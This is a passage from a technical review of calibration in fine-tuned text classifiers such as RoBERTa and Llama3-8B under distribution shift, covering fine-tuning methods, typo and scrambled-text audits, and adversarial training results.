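Labelling errors are the easiest to overlook. TwitterPPDB counts two tweets as paraphrases if they share a link, but people can link to the same article and say different things about it. Suppose a two-class classifier has 95% confidence in every prediction, and a careful reader would agree with 95% of them. If 5% of the dataset's labels are wrong at random, the classifier's measured accuracy is 90.5%, so it appears overconfident by 4.5 points. Label errors may account for some of RoBERTa's calibration error of 9.55 on TwitterPPDB.

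The difficulty of a test set matters at least as much as its difference from the training set. In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama3-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, on multiple-choice science questions. After ordinary fine-tuning on ARC-Easy, its ECE was 6.54 on ARC-Easy and 18.25 on the harder ARC-Challenge. Fine-tuning on ARC-Challenge instead gave an ECE of 17.24 on ARC-Challenge, which removed only about 1 point of the nearly 12-point gap. The choice of training set also made little difference on SciQ, another set of science questions, where the ECE was 6.42 after training on SciQ and 6.72 after training on ARC-Easy.

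This comparison is an imperfect control because the two models saw different training questions, and a model can become overconfident by overfitting a small training set. It is still the most useful check in these experiments. Desai and Durrett did not use the training splits of MNLI, TwitterPPDB and HellaSWAG, so we can't tell from their results how well calibrated RoBERTa would have been on HellaSWAG after training on it.

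Even one dataset can contain a shift. Desai and Durrett made their HellaSWAG test set by cutting the published development set in half. On the half they used for testing, RoBERTa had 41.68% accuracy and an ECE of 11.93, which is the most-quoted result in their paper. On the other half, it had 59.03% accuracy and an ECE of 5.71. With about 5,000 questions in each half, a random split would rarely produce a difference of more than 3 points in accuracy, so the halves must contain different kinds of question, perhaps because the cut followed the order of the file.

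Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, replaced the single swap with a gradual one. He used three sets of reviews labelled positive or negative: IMDb (fairly long film reviews by registered users), Rotten Tomatoes (short film reviews by professional critics) and Yelp (reviews of businesses). For each of the six ordered source-target pairs, he built a sequence of 100 test sets of 250 reviews, ranging from all source reviews to all target reviews. He trained only the output layer of pretrained BERT, DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT) and RoBERTa classifiers.

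Mixing controls the dose of the shift but doesn't separate its ingredients. It also can't locate a point at which calibration suddenly breaks. If a share $s$ of the reviews comes from the target, the overall gap between confidence and accuracy for a fixed classifier is

$$G(s) = (1-s)\,G_{\text{source}} + s\,G_{\text{target}}$$

This is a straight line between the two ends. With fixed bins, the L1 error can fall below the corresponding line because gaps of opposite sign cancel, but it can't rise above that line except through sampling noise. The gradual design is more useful for comparing correction methods that adapt to each unlabelled test set, which was Moreo's purpose. He proved that a perfect method for any one of three problems (calibrating scores, estimating the share of positive texts, and predicting accuracy) would solve the other two. In his experiments, which also included other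 data and a shift in class shares, methods borrowed from one problem were often competitive with those designed for another.

His calibration figures need converting before they can be compared with those above. He reports the squared L2 error multiplied by 100, computed on the positive-class score with 15 bins, so a value of 1.0 means an L2 error of 0.10. Sampling noise also inflates his figures on small test sets. With 250 reviews and at least one in every bin, even a perfectly calibrated classifier would score about 1.0.

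### Keeping the pretrained features

Four groups of researchers added terms to the fine-tuning loss and tested the result on unfamiliar text. He, Chen and Zhu (2023), in *Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models*, observed that RoBERTa is fairly well calibrated before fine-tuning. On text from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, its ECE at predicting masked words was 3.89 with 15% of the words masked and 4.30 with 50%. They hypothesize that fine-tuning overwrites the features that make it well calibrated.

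They therefore made the model keep practising the pretraining task while it learned to classify:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log q(y\mid x) + \lambda \sum_{i\in M} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(p^{0}_i\,\|\,p_i\right) + \beta\,\lVert f(x)\rVert$$

The first term is the usual cross-entropy on the labelled text. In the second term, $M$ is the set of masked positions in a piece of unlabelled text, $p_i$ is the model's current distribution over words at position $i$, and $p^0_i$ is the original pretrained model's distribution. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far $p_i$ has drifted from $p^0_i$. The third term discourages long text vectors, which tend to go with high confidence. A simpler version masks words in the task's own texts and uses the true words as targets.

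They tested RoBERTa on Desai and Durrett's splits, again with 10 bins and five runs.

| Training | SNLI | MNLI | QQP | TwitterPPDB | SWAG | HellaSWAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.21 | 4.06 | 2.44 | 10.09 | 1.38 | 8.80 |
| Masking on the task's own texts | 0.67 | 1.26 | 0.57 | 6.49 | 0.91 | 7.64 |
| Masking on WikiText-103 | 1.09 | 1.20 | 0.91 | 1.27 | 1.94 | 5.23 |
| The same with label smoothing | 1.48 | 1.90 | 0.77 | 2.21 | 1.20 | 1.62 |

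Accuracy stayed within about 1 point of ordinary training on the familiar datasets. Unlike label smoothing alone, the method improved calibration on both familiar and shifted text in most cases, so it can't just have lowered confidence everywhere. The results in the last row were obtained with some smoothing, but the values were between 0.01 and 0.05, far below Desai and Durrett's 0.1. Training took 1.5 to 2 times as long.

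It is less clear how much of this improvement would survive on a shift that nobody had prepared for. He et al. chose the weights in the loss using validation data from the shifted datasets as well as the familiar ones, settling on $\lambda = 4$ for the paraphrase task and 0.3 for inference, for example. They did not use shifted data to tune the ordinary model, and even temperature scaling would do much better on HellaSWAG if the temperature were fitted using some HellaSWAG labels.

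Differences of a few points can also come from routine training choices. The ordinary model in He and colleagues' table has an ECE of 8.80 on HellaSWAG, while Desai and Durrett got 11.93 from the same model and data. The main differences they list are a decreasing learning rate and the absence of gradient clipping, which limits the size of each update.

The evidence for their explanation is mixed. Penalising any movement of the weights away from their pretrained values is a more direct way to preserve features, and it reduced the ECE on MNLI to 0.87, but the ECE was still 8.01 on TwitterPPDB and 8.21 on HellaSWAG. The source of the extra text mattered mainly on TwitterPPDB. Without the pretrained model's distributions as targets, masking on WikiText-103 gave an ECE of 2.86 on TwitterPPDB, compared with 6.49 for masking on the task's own texts, while both gave 7.64 on HellaSWAG.

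### Training on artificial examples

Kong, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrated Language Model Fine-Tuning for In- and Out-of-Distribution Data*, kept the labelled dataset but added artificial examples to it. Their picture is that the vectors of natural texts lie on a thin surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible vectors. They wanted confidence to change smoothly along the surface and to be low away from it. The loss is

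$$\mathcal{F} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}} + \lambda_{\mathrm{on}} R_{\mathrm{on}} + \lambda_{\mathrm{off}} R_{\mathrm{off}}$$

For the on-manifold term, the procedure picks two training texts, say a sports article and a politics article, and shifts the input vectors of the first slightly, by at most 0.0001 per coordinate, so that its features move towards those of the second. The new example is labelled 90% sports and 10% politics, and $R_{\mathrm{on}}$ penalises predictions that differ from this label. This is close to label smoothing, except that the 10% goes to the class the example has moved towards. If both articles are about sports, there is no smoothing.

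For the off-manifold term, the procedure moves the vectors ten times as far in the direction that most increases the loss. Adversarial training changes the vectors in a similar way but trains the model to still give the right label. Here $R_{\mathrm{off}}$ is the negative entropy of the prediction, so training pushes the model towards equal probabilities for all classes on these examples.

With BERT on six topic-classification tasks, the new method lowered clean ECE from 6.7–11.6 to 3.0–4.4. The improvement over simpler methods was smaller. On the full 20 Newsgroups dataset, ECE was 11.61 for ordinary BERT, 8.17 with temperature scaling, 6.15 with label smoothing and 4.43 with the new method. The off-manifold term seems to contribute little to these results. On a version with 15 of the 20 newsgroups, the on-manifold term alone, with a larger nudge, had a lower ECE than both terms together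 (2.77 versus 3.69) and higher accuracy.

Kong and colleagues report detection scores on shifted text, but no ECE. Most of these texts, such as film-review sentences given to a newsgroup classifier, belong to none of the training classes. They flagged every text with confidence below a threshold and averaged the F1 score over thresholds up to 50%. With the film reviews, this score rose from 21.65 to 63.92. That is good evidence that the model becomes unsure about text outside its training classes, but it isn't evidence about reworded text or a new domain with the same classes.

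Kong and colleagues' baseline results complicate the claim that pretrained transformers are calibrated on familiar text. On the 15 newsgroups, replacing a small convolutional network with BERT raised accuracy from 83.9% to 87.4% but also raised ECE from 4.0 to 9.5. Desai and Durrett, whose models had calibration errors of about 2 points, trained on between 73,547 and 549,368 examples for at most three passes. Kong and colleagues had more classes and only 7,010 to 22,552 examples, and they allowed up to ten passes on the newsgroup and scientific-article tasks. A practitioner with a few thousand labelled texts should probably expect calibration error closer to that of Kong and colleagues.

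### Invariance across environments

The toxicity classifier with the grammar shortcut comes from Zheng and colleagues, who also tested whether training can discourage such shortcuts. Their methods divide the training comments into environments, groups in which the shortcut works to different degrees. The method called V-REx minimises

$$\sum_{e=1}^{m} R_e + \beta\,\mathrm{Var}(R_1,\dots,R_m)$$

where $R_e$ is the average cross-entropy in environment $e$. Suppose a classifier that leans on a shortcut has losses of 0.2 and 0.6 in two environments, and one that ignores it has 0.45 in both. Ordinary training prefers the first, because 0.8 is less than 0.9. The variance of 0.2 and 0.6 is 0.04, so with $\beta = 10$ the first scores 1.2 and the second still scores 0.9. Two alternatives, MMD and CORAL, penalise differences between the environments' text vectors instead of their losses. MMD compares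 average features, and CORAL compares how the features vary together.

In an artificial test, GPT-3 was used to add grammatical mistakes to the toxic comments in the training data and to the harmless ones in the test data. Ordinary BERT learned to treat the mistakes as a sign of toxicity, and its test accuracy was only 6%, with an ECE of 68 points. V-REx with the strongest penalty, $\beta = 100$, improved these figures to 16% and 51 points, but its accuracy was still far below the 50% expected from random guessing.

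The more realistic test used ordinary comments from a news platform for training and GPT-3 text for testing, with human labels. One test set continued sentences found on the web, and the other contained remarks by imaginary people in heated arguments. Ordinary BERT had an ECE of 10 points on the first and 31 on the second. Zheng and colleagues give no ECE for ordinary comments in this experiment, so it is unknown how much the ECE rose on GPT-3 text.

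The results depended on the data used to choose $\beta$. When it was chosen with a held-out environment from the training data, none of the invariance methods was significantly better than ordinary training. When it was chosen with labelled samples of the GPT-3 text, one combination clearly helped on the heated arguments. V-REx with environments based on how toxic a comment seemed from its metadata alone lowered ECE from 32 points to 21.

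Even that gain may come mostly from the predictions becoming less confident. The average cross-entropy fell from 1.02 to 0.69, which is the score of a two-class model that assigns 50% to each class on every example. The F1 score for toxicity rose from 0.14 to 0.18, but it varied by 0.11 between runs. Anyone with labelled samples of the new text could instead fit a temperature to them, which takes less computation, but Zheng and colleagues did not test this.

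### Anchoring to an early version of the model

Xie and colleagues return to a pattern familiar from image classifiers, in which calibration is best early in training and then gets worse while accuracy creeps up. For Llama3-8B they used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. Their method saves the model at the pass with the best calibration on validation data and then trains with the loss

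$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}} + \alpha\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^{\text{early}}\,\|\,p) + \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)$$

Here $p$ is the current prediction and $p^{\text{early}}$ is the saved model's prediction for the same question. To compute the third distribution, $q$, the method averages the saved model's feature vectors for each class into a prototype, compares every training example with the prototypes, and turns the similarities into probabilities.

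The second term is label smoothing with a different amount for each question. Adding it to the cross-entropy is equivalent, apart from a constant and an overall scale, to training on the target $(y + \alpha p^{\text{early}})/(1+\alpha)$. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the target for the correct answer is 99.8% if the early model assigned it 99% probability and 93.3% if the early model assigned it 60%, whereas ordinary smoothing would set both targets to 90%.

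The next table shows results for a model trained only on ARC-Easy. CommonsenseQA consists of everyday questions, so it is further from the training data than the other two shifted datasets.

| Training | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | SciQ | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.54 | 18.25 | 6.72 | 25.42 |
| Label smoothing | 3.83 | 18.69 | 4.98 | 21.82 |
| Early-model anchor | 1.67 | 9.25 | 2.50 | 12.48 |

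After ordinary fine-tuning, Llama3-8B's confidence responded far less to distribution shift than RoBERTa's had on HellaSWAG. Llama3-8B was overconfident at every level of shift. Its mean confidence fell only 2 points, from 99.4% on ARC-Easy to 97.5% on CommonsenseQA, while its accuracy fell 21 points.

Label smoothing had quite different effects here than in 2020. It improved calibration on the familiar questions because this model was already overconfident there. On ARC-Challenge, where the model's confidence was much too high, smoothing didn't help, because accuracy fell from 79.81% to 76.17% and offset the drop in confidence. The effect of a fixed $\alpha$ of 0.1 on calibration depends on how overconfident the model would be without smoothing and on how smoothing changes accuracy.

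The early-model anchor roughly halved calibration error on ARC-Challenge and CommonsenseQA and reduced it slightly more on SciQ. Accuracy fell 2 points on ARC-Challenge and rose 1 point on CommonsenseQA. In Xie and colleagues' in-domain tests on ARC-Challenge, ECE was 3.60 with the early model as the anchor and 9.71 with a later, slightly more accurate one.

The closest competitor was IB-EDL, which limits the evidence a model can assign to each answer. Its calibration errors were 11.14 on ARC-Challenge and 16.05 on CommonsenseQA. On ARC-Easy, the in-domain dataset, its ECE depended heavily on the choice of bins: it was 2.53 with the standard measure but 5.82 with an adaptive one that adjusts the bins to the data. The early-model anchor had 1.67 and 1.79. The main comparison leaves out temperature scaling, the alternative that needs the least compute. A single temperature fitted on ARC-Easy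 would have had to correct an error of 6.54 there and one of 25.42 on CommonsenseQA.

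## Audits with typos, rewording and scrambled text

A rise in ECE between two datasets can come from new subjects, harder items or different annotators. Editing the test items rules out most of these explanations, because each edited text can be compared with its original. This pairing also reduces sampling error. If typos change 17% of a classifier's predictions on 300 texts and lower its accuracy from 86% to 76%, the standard error of the drop is at most 2.3 points. With two separate sets of 300 texts, it would be about 3.2 points.

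This comparison works only if the original label still fits the edited text.

### Checking labels after an edit

*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations* (Moradi and Samwald, 2021) tested BERT, RoBERTa and two other models with 14 kinds of edit. It measured task performance, not calibration. Twenty people also compared edited texts with the originals. They judged that 94% of the texts with misspellings, changes of letter case, repeated words or altered verb forms kept their meaning. For texts with deleted words, added or removed negations, reordered words or synonym swaps, they judged that 39% still made sense and matched their label, 12% made sense but needed a different label, and 49% no longer made sense.

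Swapping words for synonyms from an automatic thesaurus can produce unnatural wording. One question about the diameter of a golf ball became "What is the diam of a golf game ball?"

For deletions, negations and synonyms, three annotators checked the edits until they had 200 usable texts per dataset, spending about a minute on each text they checked. They corrected labels where they could and discarded the other unusable texts. On film reviews, they checked 238 texts with up to one deleted word and 452 with up to four, so the usable share fell from 84% to 44%. For synonyms, it fell from 90% to 69%. Participants in the user study were stricter and found only about half of the riskier edits usable, with or without a new label. Their sample included reordered text, which the annotators hadn't screened, but that probably explains only part of the difference.

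Keeping the old labels after an edit has changed the correct ones makes a classifier look overconfident, just as random labelling errors do. Suppose a calibrated two-class classifier has accuracy $a$ and the edit reverses the correct label for a share $q$ of the texts. The old labels then create a false gap of $q(2a-1)$ between confidence and measured accuracy. At 90% accuracy, 6% of reversed labels create 4.8 points of apparent overconfidence and 12% create 9.6 points, which can be more than the real effect of typos.

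### Capital letters and a correction fitted on clean text

Two preprints from November 2026 describe audits that edit the inputs of typed-decision models. These classifiers take a text and a list of possible answers, such as ticket categories, and return a probability for each answer.

*Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* tests Laya, which has 421 million weights, and Maya-v1, a version of Laya fine-tuned on synthetic texts. The researchers edited four test sets in six ways: adding typos at two rates, changing the text to all capitals, changing it to lower case without punctuation, keeping only the first half of each text, and removing its tone. All capitals hurt Laya most, reducing its accuracy from 68% to 50%.

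They measure error with macro-ECE, the unweighted average of the ECEs for groups of questions with the same type and number of options. A group of 25 texts therefore counts as much as a group of 681.

The study also tests whether a correction fitted on clean text still works after the edit. The correction is a histogram map, which sorts labelled texts by confidence into up to eight groups of equal size and records the accuracy in each group. It then replaces each new text's confidence with the accuracy of the group it falls into. If 34 of 40 labelled texts with confidence between 0.93 and 0.97 are classified correctly, every later confidence in that range becomes 0.85. The predicted class stays the same. Unlike a single temperature, the map can raise confidence in one range and lower it in another.

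| Model | Clean text, no map | Capitals, no map | Capitals, map from clean text | Capitals, map from capitals | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base Laya | 0.170 | 0.260 | 0.169 | 0.116 | 63% |
| Maya-v1 | 0.056 | 0.202 | 0.160 | 0.091 | 38% |

The last column gives the share of avoidable error that the clean-text map removes, where avoidable error is the error that a map fitted on the capitals removes. This share is $(0.260-0.169)/(0.260-0.116)$ for the base model and $(0.202-0.160)/(0.202-0.091)$ for Maya-v1.

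A map fitted on clean text corrects only the miscalibration that appears on clean text. Suppose a classifier has 95% confidence and is right 90% of the time on clean text, but only 70% of the time on text in capitals. The map lowers 95% to 90%, which reduces the gap on capitals from 25 points to 20. If the classifier had been right 95% of the time on clean text, the map would have changed nothing. The base model probably recovered more because it was poorly calibrated to begin with, so its map made a large correction, whereas Maya-v1's error on clean text was only 0.056. In both models, the map reduced the error on capitals by less than it reduced the error on clean text.

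The shares may be too high. Even the maps fitted on capitals left errors of 0.116 and 0.091, and some of that is probably sampling noise, since the macro average gives small groups the same weight as large ones. If all the error counted as avoidable, the clean-text map would have recovered 35% and 21%. The study's text doesn't identify which four of its seven sets were edited and gives no intervals for these figures. Any four of the sets together contain between 324 and 847 texts.

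A correction also helped less on unedited text from a set it had not been fitted on. The researchers fitted a separate temperature for each question group on six of the sets and tested on the seventh, rotating through all seven. The base model's macro-ECE fell from 0.143 to 0.099, compared with 0.073 when texts from every set were available for fitting. ECE rose on two of the sets, from 0.058 to 0.092 on one with texts in 12 languages and from 0.143 to 0.156 on one with urgency ratings. A single language model wrote and labelled all seven sets, so the correction might help even less on text from a new source.

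Capital letters are also the easiest of the larger edits to interpret, because they leave the wording alone. Cutting a complaint in half can remove the sentence that decides its category, and removing the tone can change how urgent a message is. (Capitals can signal urgency too, but they rarely change what a message is about.)

### Typos and a larger error without them

*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) found smaller effects. The audit covers five typed-decision models with 0.8 to 27 billion weights, all built on the Qwen3.5 language model. The edits are typos in 5%, 10% or 20% of the longer content words, an added irrelevant sentence, and conversion to lower case with punctuation removed. The typo generator doesn't change words such as "not" and "never", so it can't reverse a statement.

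In two of the test sets, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The first, e-SNLI, consists of SNLI pairs with human explanations. The second, HANS, consists of pairs whose shared words can mislead a classifier. For example, "The judge near the lawyer smiled" contains the words "the lawyer smiled" but doesn't imply that the lawyer did. Each set has 300 pairs. The smallest model, Tev1-0.8B, answered a multiple-choice question and a yes/no question about each pair.

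| Test | ECE, unedited | Change in ECE with 20% typos |
|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI, multiple choice | 0.037 | +0.030 |
| e-SNLI, yes/no | 0.018 | +0.038 |
| HANS, multiple choice | 0.213 | +0.069 |
| HANS, yes/no | 0.278 | −0.014 |

The 95% intervals are −0.02 to 0.09 for the first row and −0.01 to 0.09 for the second, so neither rise is clearly different from zero. Delaunay suggests that typos slightly lowered the error in the last row because they broke up the exact word matches that had misled the model. That is plausible, but the interval for that row is −0.07 to 0.08, so the error may not have changed.

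The typos lowered accuracy on the multiple-choice question by 10 points on e-SNLI and 13 on HANS, and changed 17% and 27% of the predictions, respectively. ECE rose less because the model also became less confident. Mean confidence can't exceed accuracy by more than the ECE, so mean confidence must have fallen by at least about 2 points on e-SNLI and 6 on HANS.

Miscalibration on unedited HANS outweighed the effect of surface edits for Tev1-0.8B, but Delaunay's conclusion that it does so at every model size is too broad. Tev1-0.8B had a mean confidence of 87.6% on HANS but an accuracy of 66.3%, a familiar result of relying on a shortcut. Its ECE was 0.176 higher on HANS than on e-SNLI, about six times the increase that typos caused on e-SNLI. Tev1-4B had an ECE of 0.029 on e-SNLI and 0.030 on HANS, and the 27-billion-parameter model was better calibrated on HANS than on e-SNLI. These two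 models had hardly any shortcut error to compare with the effect of an edit.

Temperature scaling with labels from HANS removed most of Tev1-0.8B's calibration error on that dataset, lowering ECE from 0.213 to 0.042 in five-fold cross-validation. The audit doesn't test whether a temperature fitted on e-SNLI would have done the same.

Changes outside the text can matter nearly as much as typos. When Delaunay put the multiple-choice question before the yes/no question in a single request, Tev1-0.8B changed 12% of its yes/no answers on e-SNLI, and its yes/no accuracy fell from 92.0% to 82.7%. Typos in 20% of the content words lowered accuracy on the same question by 12 points. An audit of edited text therefore has to keep the rest of the request fixed.

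Both preprints measure calibration on the highest probability instead of the "confidence" field that these models return. For most of the models, that field measures how concentrated the probabilities are, from 0 to 1. An answer with a probability of 0.896 can have a "confidence" of 0.632. On Laya's multiple-choice and rating questions, the ECE was 0.072 for the highest probability and 0.307 for the "confidence" field, so an auditor who used "confidence" by mistake would find a large calibration error before making any edits.

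### Why the two audits differ

The edits are not equally severe. Converting text to capitals changes every word that isn't already in capitals, while Delaunay's heaviest typo setting leaves four fifths of the longer content words intact. Capitals are also rarer than lower case in ordinary text, so a model's training data probably contained fewer of them. Delaunay didn't test capitals, but the nearest equivalent, converting text to lower case, changed ECE by at most 0.05 on any dataset or model.

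Model size probably matters too. Laya has about half as many weights as Tev1-0.8B, the smallest model in Delaunay's audit. There, 20% typos changed 17% of Tev1-0.8B's multiple-choice predictions on e-SNLI, but only 5% to 8% of those from three larger models. The models' developers also used different training methods, so size may not explain the whole difference.

The difference in measures also makes the gap look wider. Delaunay reports an ordinary ECE for each dataset. Laya's macro-ECE on the full clean pool was 0.143. Its ordinary ECE on the same texts was 0.073, because overconfidence in one question group offset underconfidence in another. Changes in the two measures are therefore not directly comparable.

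The results may also partly overlap because of sampling error. Delaunay's interval for e-SNLI includes rises of up to 0.09, and the base Laya model's macro-ECE rose by the same amount on text in capitals. Maya-v1's rise of 0.146 is harder to reconcile with the typo results. But Maya-v1 was more accurate than the base model on text in capitals (75% against 50%) and had a lower calibration error, so its larger rise doesn't mean that fine-tuning left it worse off.

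Capitals and typos change how words look. Neither audit included paraphrases, which change the words themselves, so neither result is a general estimate of the effect of rewording.

### Scrambled text

Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021), in *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, fine-tuned RoBERTa on five datasets and then edited the test texts in nine ways that destroyed their meaning, so that no label fit. The edits included sorting the words alphabetically, reversing or shuffling them, and dropping or replacing the half that mattered least to the prediction. In one pair of sentences, RoBERTa was 99% confident that the second followed from the first. After the researchers sorted the second sentence's words alphabetically, producing "back certain distinctions imperative in is looking making on past the", RoBERTa gave the same answer with 97% confidence.

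The table shows percentages for all nine edits together. MRPC is a set of sentence pairs for paraphrase detection.

| Dataset | Accuracy, intact text | Confidence, intact text | Confidence, scrambled text |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 87.3 | 98.3 | 94.6 |
| SNLI | 90.9 | 98.4 | 92.5 |
| QQP | 90.7 | 98.9 | 98.8 |
| MRPC | 89.5 | 98.4 | 97.8 |
| SST-2 | 94.0 | 99.8 | 99.1 |

The last column appears to show extreme overconfidence, which ECE can't measure here because the text has no correct label. Gupta and colleagues instead argue that a reliable classifier would spread its probability evenly on such text, giving 50% confidence with two classes or 33% with three.

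Scrambling the text removed most of its meaning for human readers. Crowd workers marked about 94% of the sorted and shuffled sentences as incomprehensible, compared with 8% of the originals. When other workers labeled scrambled texts, they were right 35% of the time on MNLI and 49% on SST-2, which is close to guessing.

The result of an audit can depend entirely on whether the auditor treats the original labels as valid for the altered text. On alphabetically sorted film reviews from SST-2, RoBERTa kept its original prediction 83% of the time and had 99% confidence. If the original labels still applied, its accuracy could be at most 89%, and it would be overconfident by at least 10 points. If they didn't, its calibration error would be undefined.

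Even on intact SNLI text, RoBERTa's confidence exceeded its accuracy by 7.5 points, whereas Desai and Durrett measured an ECE of only 1.9 points for RoBERTa on SNLI. Both groups trained for at most three epochs, so other training choices must account for the difference.

Gupta and colleagues also tried three methods that usually improve calibration, including focal loss, which gives less weight to training texts that the model already classifies correctly with high confidence. Agreement is the share of predictions that stayed the same after an edit that reordered or copied words.

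| Method, on MNLI | ECE, intact text | Agreement, reordered text |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.11 | 82.4% |
| Label smoothing | 0.06 | 81.9% |
| Focal loss | 0.05 | 80.4% |
| Temperature scaling | 0.09 | 81.5% |

All three methods lowered the error on intact text, but none changed agreement much. Gupta and colleagues conclude that calibration doesn't improve the response to scrambled text, but agreement is the wrong measure for that claim. Temperature scaling never changes a prediction, so it can't change agreement, and the small difference in the table must have another cause. The comparison doesn't show how far the three methods lowered confidence on scrambled text. Temperature scaling was unreliable even on intact text, where it raised the ECE on SST-2 from 0.05 to 0.24. At 94% accuracy, overconfidence can account for at most 0.06 of that, so the model must have become strongly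 underconfident.

A second experiment gives better evidence. The researchers rejected every text on which the classifier's confidence, after temperature scaling, fell below a threshold. They set the threshold so that accuracy on intact text would drop by no more than about 3 points. This caught 58% of the scrambled texts on MNLI and 36% on SST-2, so calibrated confidence was a weak way to recognise text that has no correct label.

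Training on scrambled examples worked much better. With an extra class called "invalid", RoBERTa detected 97% of the scrambled texts on MNLI and 96% on SST-2, and its accuracy on intact text fell by 1 to 2 points. Training on one type of edit helped the model detect similar edits, but not all others. A model trained to reject alphabetically sorted text detected 99% of shuffled texts, but only 29% of texts with half their words removed. The experiment didn't measure how often such a model would reject text with typos that a person can still read.

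## Experiments on adversarial training

Gupta and colleagues trained RoBERTa to reject text that had lost its meaning. Adversarial training has a different aim, which is for the classifier to keep the right label when a text changes only slightly. For each training text, the procedure looks for the permitted change that raises the loss most. It then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed version:

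$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\tilde{x}\in\mathcal{A}(x)} \mathcal{L}(\tilde{x},y;\theta)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the weights, $\mathcal{A}(x)$ the set of permitted versions of text $x$, and $\mathcal{L}$ the cross-entropy loss. The inner maximization searches for the version with the highest loss, and the outer minimization trains the weights to reduce that loss.

The search is harder for text than for images. A program can brighten a pixel by 1%, but there is no word 1% of the way from "good" to "great". Trying every combination isn't feasible either, since a 20-word sentence with ten synonyms for each word has $11^{20}$ versions, or about $7 \times 10^{20}$. Many methods therefore alter the embeddings, the vectors that represent words inside the model. Embeddings are continuous, so the gradient of the loss gives a direction in which to move them. Kim, Mao and colleagues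 (2023), in *ROAST*, take a single step:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \delta\,\frac{g}{\max_i |g_i|}$$

Here $x$ is the text's embeddings, $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to them, and $\delta = 0.1$ is the largest change to any coordinate. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and moves the result back within range if it ends up too far from the original.

However, the altered embeddings usually match no real words, so the model trains on inputs that no one could type. The ASCC method reduces this problem by allowing only mixtures of the embeddings of synonyms. Researchers can also alter the words themselves, but this is slower and can lower accuracy. Kim and colleagues report that one fairly simple method added 15% to the time for each training step and, in their test, lowered clean accuracy from 96.3% to 95.8%.

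### What the objective does to confidence

The adversarial training objective has no calibration term, but its cross-entropy loss pulls confidence towards accuracy on the altered training data. Suppose a network classifies 85% of clean images and 60% of altered ones correctly, with the same confidence on both. Its loss on the altered images is lowest at 60% confidence, which leaves it 25 points underconfident on clean images. If the network classifies nearly all the altered training data correctly, the loss no longer limits its confidence, and it can become overconfident, as it can in ordinary training.

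Earlier results on images fit the first case. Many classifiers on RobustBench, a public leaderboard for image models trained to resist attacks, were underconfident on clean images. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Common Corruptions* (Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2022), adversarial training reduced ECE on corrupted CIFAR-10 images from 16.6% to 10.5%. This doesn't show that confidence became more responsive to corruption, because underconfidence on clean images may have offset overconfidence on corrupted ones, and higher accuracy on corrupted images would also reduce ECE.

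### Accuracy without doubt

The text results are different. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Microsoft's pretrained model DeBERTa on Rotten Tomatoes. They then ran attack tests, automated searches for edits that change a classifier's prediction. The table gives percentages for one such test, PWWS, which substitutes words, averaged over three training runs.

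| Training | Accuracy, clean | Confidence, clean | Accuracy, attacked | Confidence, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.96 | 97.08 | 20.42 | 86.04 |
| PGD | 88.24 | 97.56 | 26.70 | 87.25 |
| ASCC | 87.77 | 97.50 | 23.50 | 86.99 |

The L1 error is at least the difference between mean confidence and accuracy. After ordinary training, it was therefore at least 8 points on clean text and 66 on attacked text. After PGD training, it was at least 9 and 61 points, respectively.

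These bounds on attacked text assume that mean confidence and accuracy cover the same texts. Both figures come from running PWWS on the test set, but Raina and colleagues don't state that the confidence figure averages over every text. It might cover only the texts where the search succeeded, which were 68.5% of the test set for ordinary training. Confidence on the remaining texts can't be below 50%, so overall mean confidence would still be at least 74.7%, and the gap between confidence and accuracy at least 54 points. For PGD, the gap would be at least 46 points. Both models are therefore badly overconfident on attacked text under either reading, but PGD's 5-point advantage is less certain.

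If the averages cover the same texts, PGD training raised accuracy on attacked text by 6.3 points and confidence by 1.2, so the gap between them shrank only because the model made fewer mistakes. On clean text, accuracy fell slightly and confidence rose slightly, but both changes are small enough to be chance variation between training runs.

The test searches for edits that make the model misclassify a text, which people don't do when they reword a review. The 66-point gap therefore does not estimate overconfidence on ordinary paraphrases. With two classes, a classifier's confidence in its prediction is never below 50%, so one that is right on only 20% of texts must be overconfident by at least 30 points at any temperature.

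The original labels may also be wrong for some edited reviews, as they were for some of Moradi and Samwald's synonym swaps. If a quarter of the successful edits reversed the sentiment, the true accuracy after ordinary training would be about 38% instead of 20%, and the gap would be 48 points.

### Robustness that comes from miscalibration

Extreme confidence can make a classifier look robust when it isn't. Raina and colleagues divided the ordinary DeBERTa model's logits by a very small temperature, which raised its mean confidence on clean reviews to 99.98% and its measured accuracy under the PWWS attack from 20.42% to 59.29%. Rescaling can't change a prediction, so every edited review that fooled the original classifier would also fool the rescaled one, but the attack no longer found most of these reviews.

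An attack test uses small changes in probability to identify important words. For example, if the logits for the two classes differ by 4, confidence is 98.2%. If removing one word reduces the difference to 3, confidence falls to 95.3%, and the test marks the word as important. Dividing the logits by a temperature of $T = 0.05$ increases these differences to 80 and 60. The computer then rounds both probabilities to exactly 100%, so the word appears to have no effect.

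PWWS ranks the words of each review by importance, and Raina and colleagues compared its rankings before and after the rescaling. The average rank correlation was 0.28, where 1 would mean identical rankings, and it was 0.29 for a similar test called TextFooler. With two classes, exact arithmetic would preserve the ranking, so rounding is probably the main cause of the disagreement.

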